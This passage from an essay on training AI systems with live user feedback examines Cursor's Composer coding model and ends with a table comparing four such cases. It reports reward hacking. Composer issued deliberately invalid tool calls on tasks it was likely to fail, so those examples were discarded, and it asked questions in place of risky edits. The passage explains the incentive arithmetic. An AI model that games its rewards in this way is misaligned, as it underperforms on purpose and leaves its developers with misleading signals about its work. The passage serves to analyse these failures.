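Coding looks like a better case, because a program either works or doesn't. Cursor continuously trains Composer, the assistant in its code editor, on how programmers respond. Jackson and colleagues explain in a post that each round of training takes about five hours. Cursor turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from live use into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and checks the new version against a set of test tasks. In an A/B test, programmers kept 2.28 percent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The post gives no margins of error.

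Composer also learned to exploit two gaps in its rewards. It issues a "tool call" to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure earns −1, and a broken call earns 0 because the example is discarded. If the chance of success is p, attempting the task earns 2p − 1 on average, so a broken call scores better whenever p is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which earn −1 and so never score better than an attempt.

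The other, subtler gap was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a bad score by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to limit it, and the rate of edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live use than in a simulation, because real programmers are trying to get something done and complain if they can't. That is plausible for both of these cases, in which the user got no working code, but less so for a fault the user doesn't see. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security hole or a tangled design may cause trouble months later, perhaps for a different programmer.

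User adaptation can also distort this metric. Programmers who come to trust Composer may check its edits less carefully and keep more of them, even if the edits are no better. Users may also send fewer dissatisfied messages because they have stopped asking for things Composer does badly, like the office worker who no longer asks a chatbot about dates.

Automated tests check the code without asking the user, which avoids these problems but leaves other gaps. Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, an account of a later model, describes an exercise in which the firm deletes a feature from a working program and rewards the model for rebuilding it well enough to pass the tests. Cursor still reports unexpected reward hacking. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, compared its rewards for a bug-finding agent with how soon users switched away from it, and says that the most valuable corrections came from its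 own staff using the agent. Cognition concluded that human taste matters most, and OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after ignoring its testers.

Task success is easier to judge than emotional support, but mostly for the parts of a task that someone can check immediately. A firm could also record how much of the assistant's code is still in place after three months and how many later bugs trace back to it. Code may survive because developers are afraid to change it, so an independent review of a random sample would be useful.

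Frequent retraining also makes long tests harder. If Cursor replaces Composer every five hours, nobody uses one version long enough for it to have a measurable long-run effect. Over several months, programmers experience the effects of the whole training procedure, including its rules for turning behaviour into rewards. An experiment would therefore have to assign programmers to two different procedures, each with its own model and training data, and compare their work after several months, which would be expensive.

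### The four cases compared

| | Meta's chatbot | GPT-4o update | Ash | Composer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the learner optimize? | Predicted hearts, with helpfulness and safety | A mix of rewards, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Nothing new: the weights stayed the same | Rewards from programmers' responses, such as to its edits |
| What did the cycle select? | A signal linked to retention, and a tolerable weight on it | The version that users rated well and, reportedly, returned to most | The prompt with the highest next-day return that passed the checks | Versions without major losses on test tasks |
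| How could users adapt? | Grow attached, or tire of the warmth | Trust the model's praise and rely on it more | Come to depend on it, or recover and leave | Check its work less, or avoid its weak spots |
| What did the live test measure? | Hearts per reply | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Return the next day, with checks on messages | Edits kept, dissatisfied messages and delay |
| What did it miss? | Actual retention, and effects on users' lives | Sycophancy, and harm to a susceptible minority | Symptoms, dependence and anything slower than two days | Faults that appear months later, and loss of skill |
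| What evidence would help most? | A longer test with outcomes other than hearts | Results for susceptible users, with a veto for testers | A group that waits for access, and a small holdout | Independent review of code months later |
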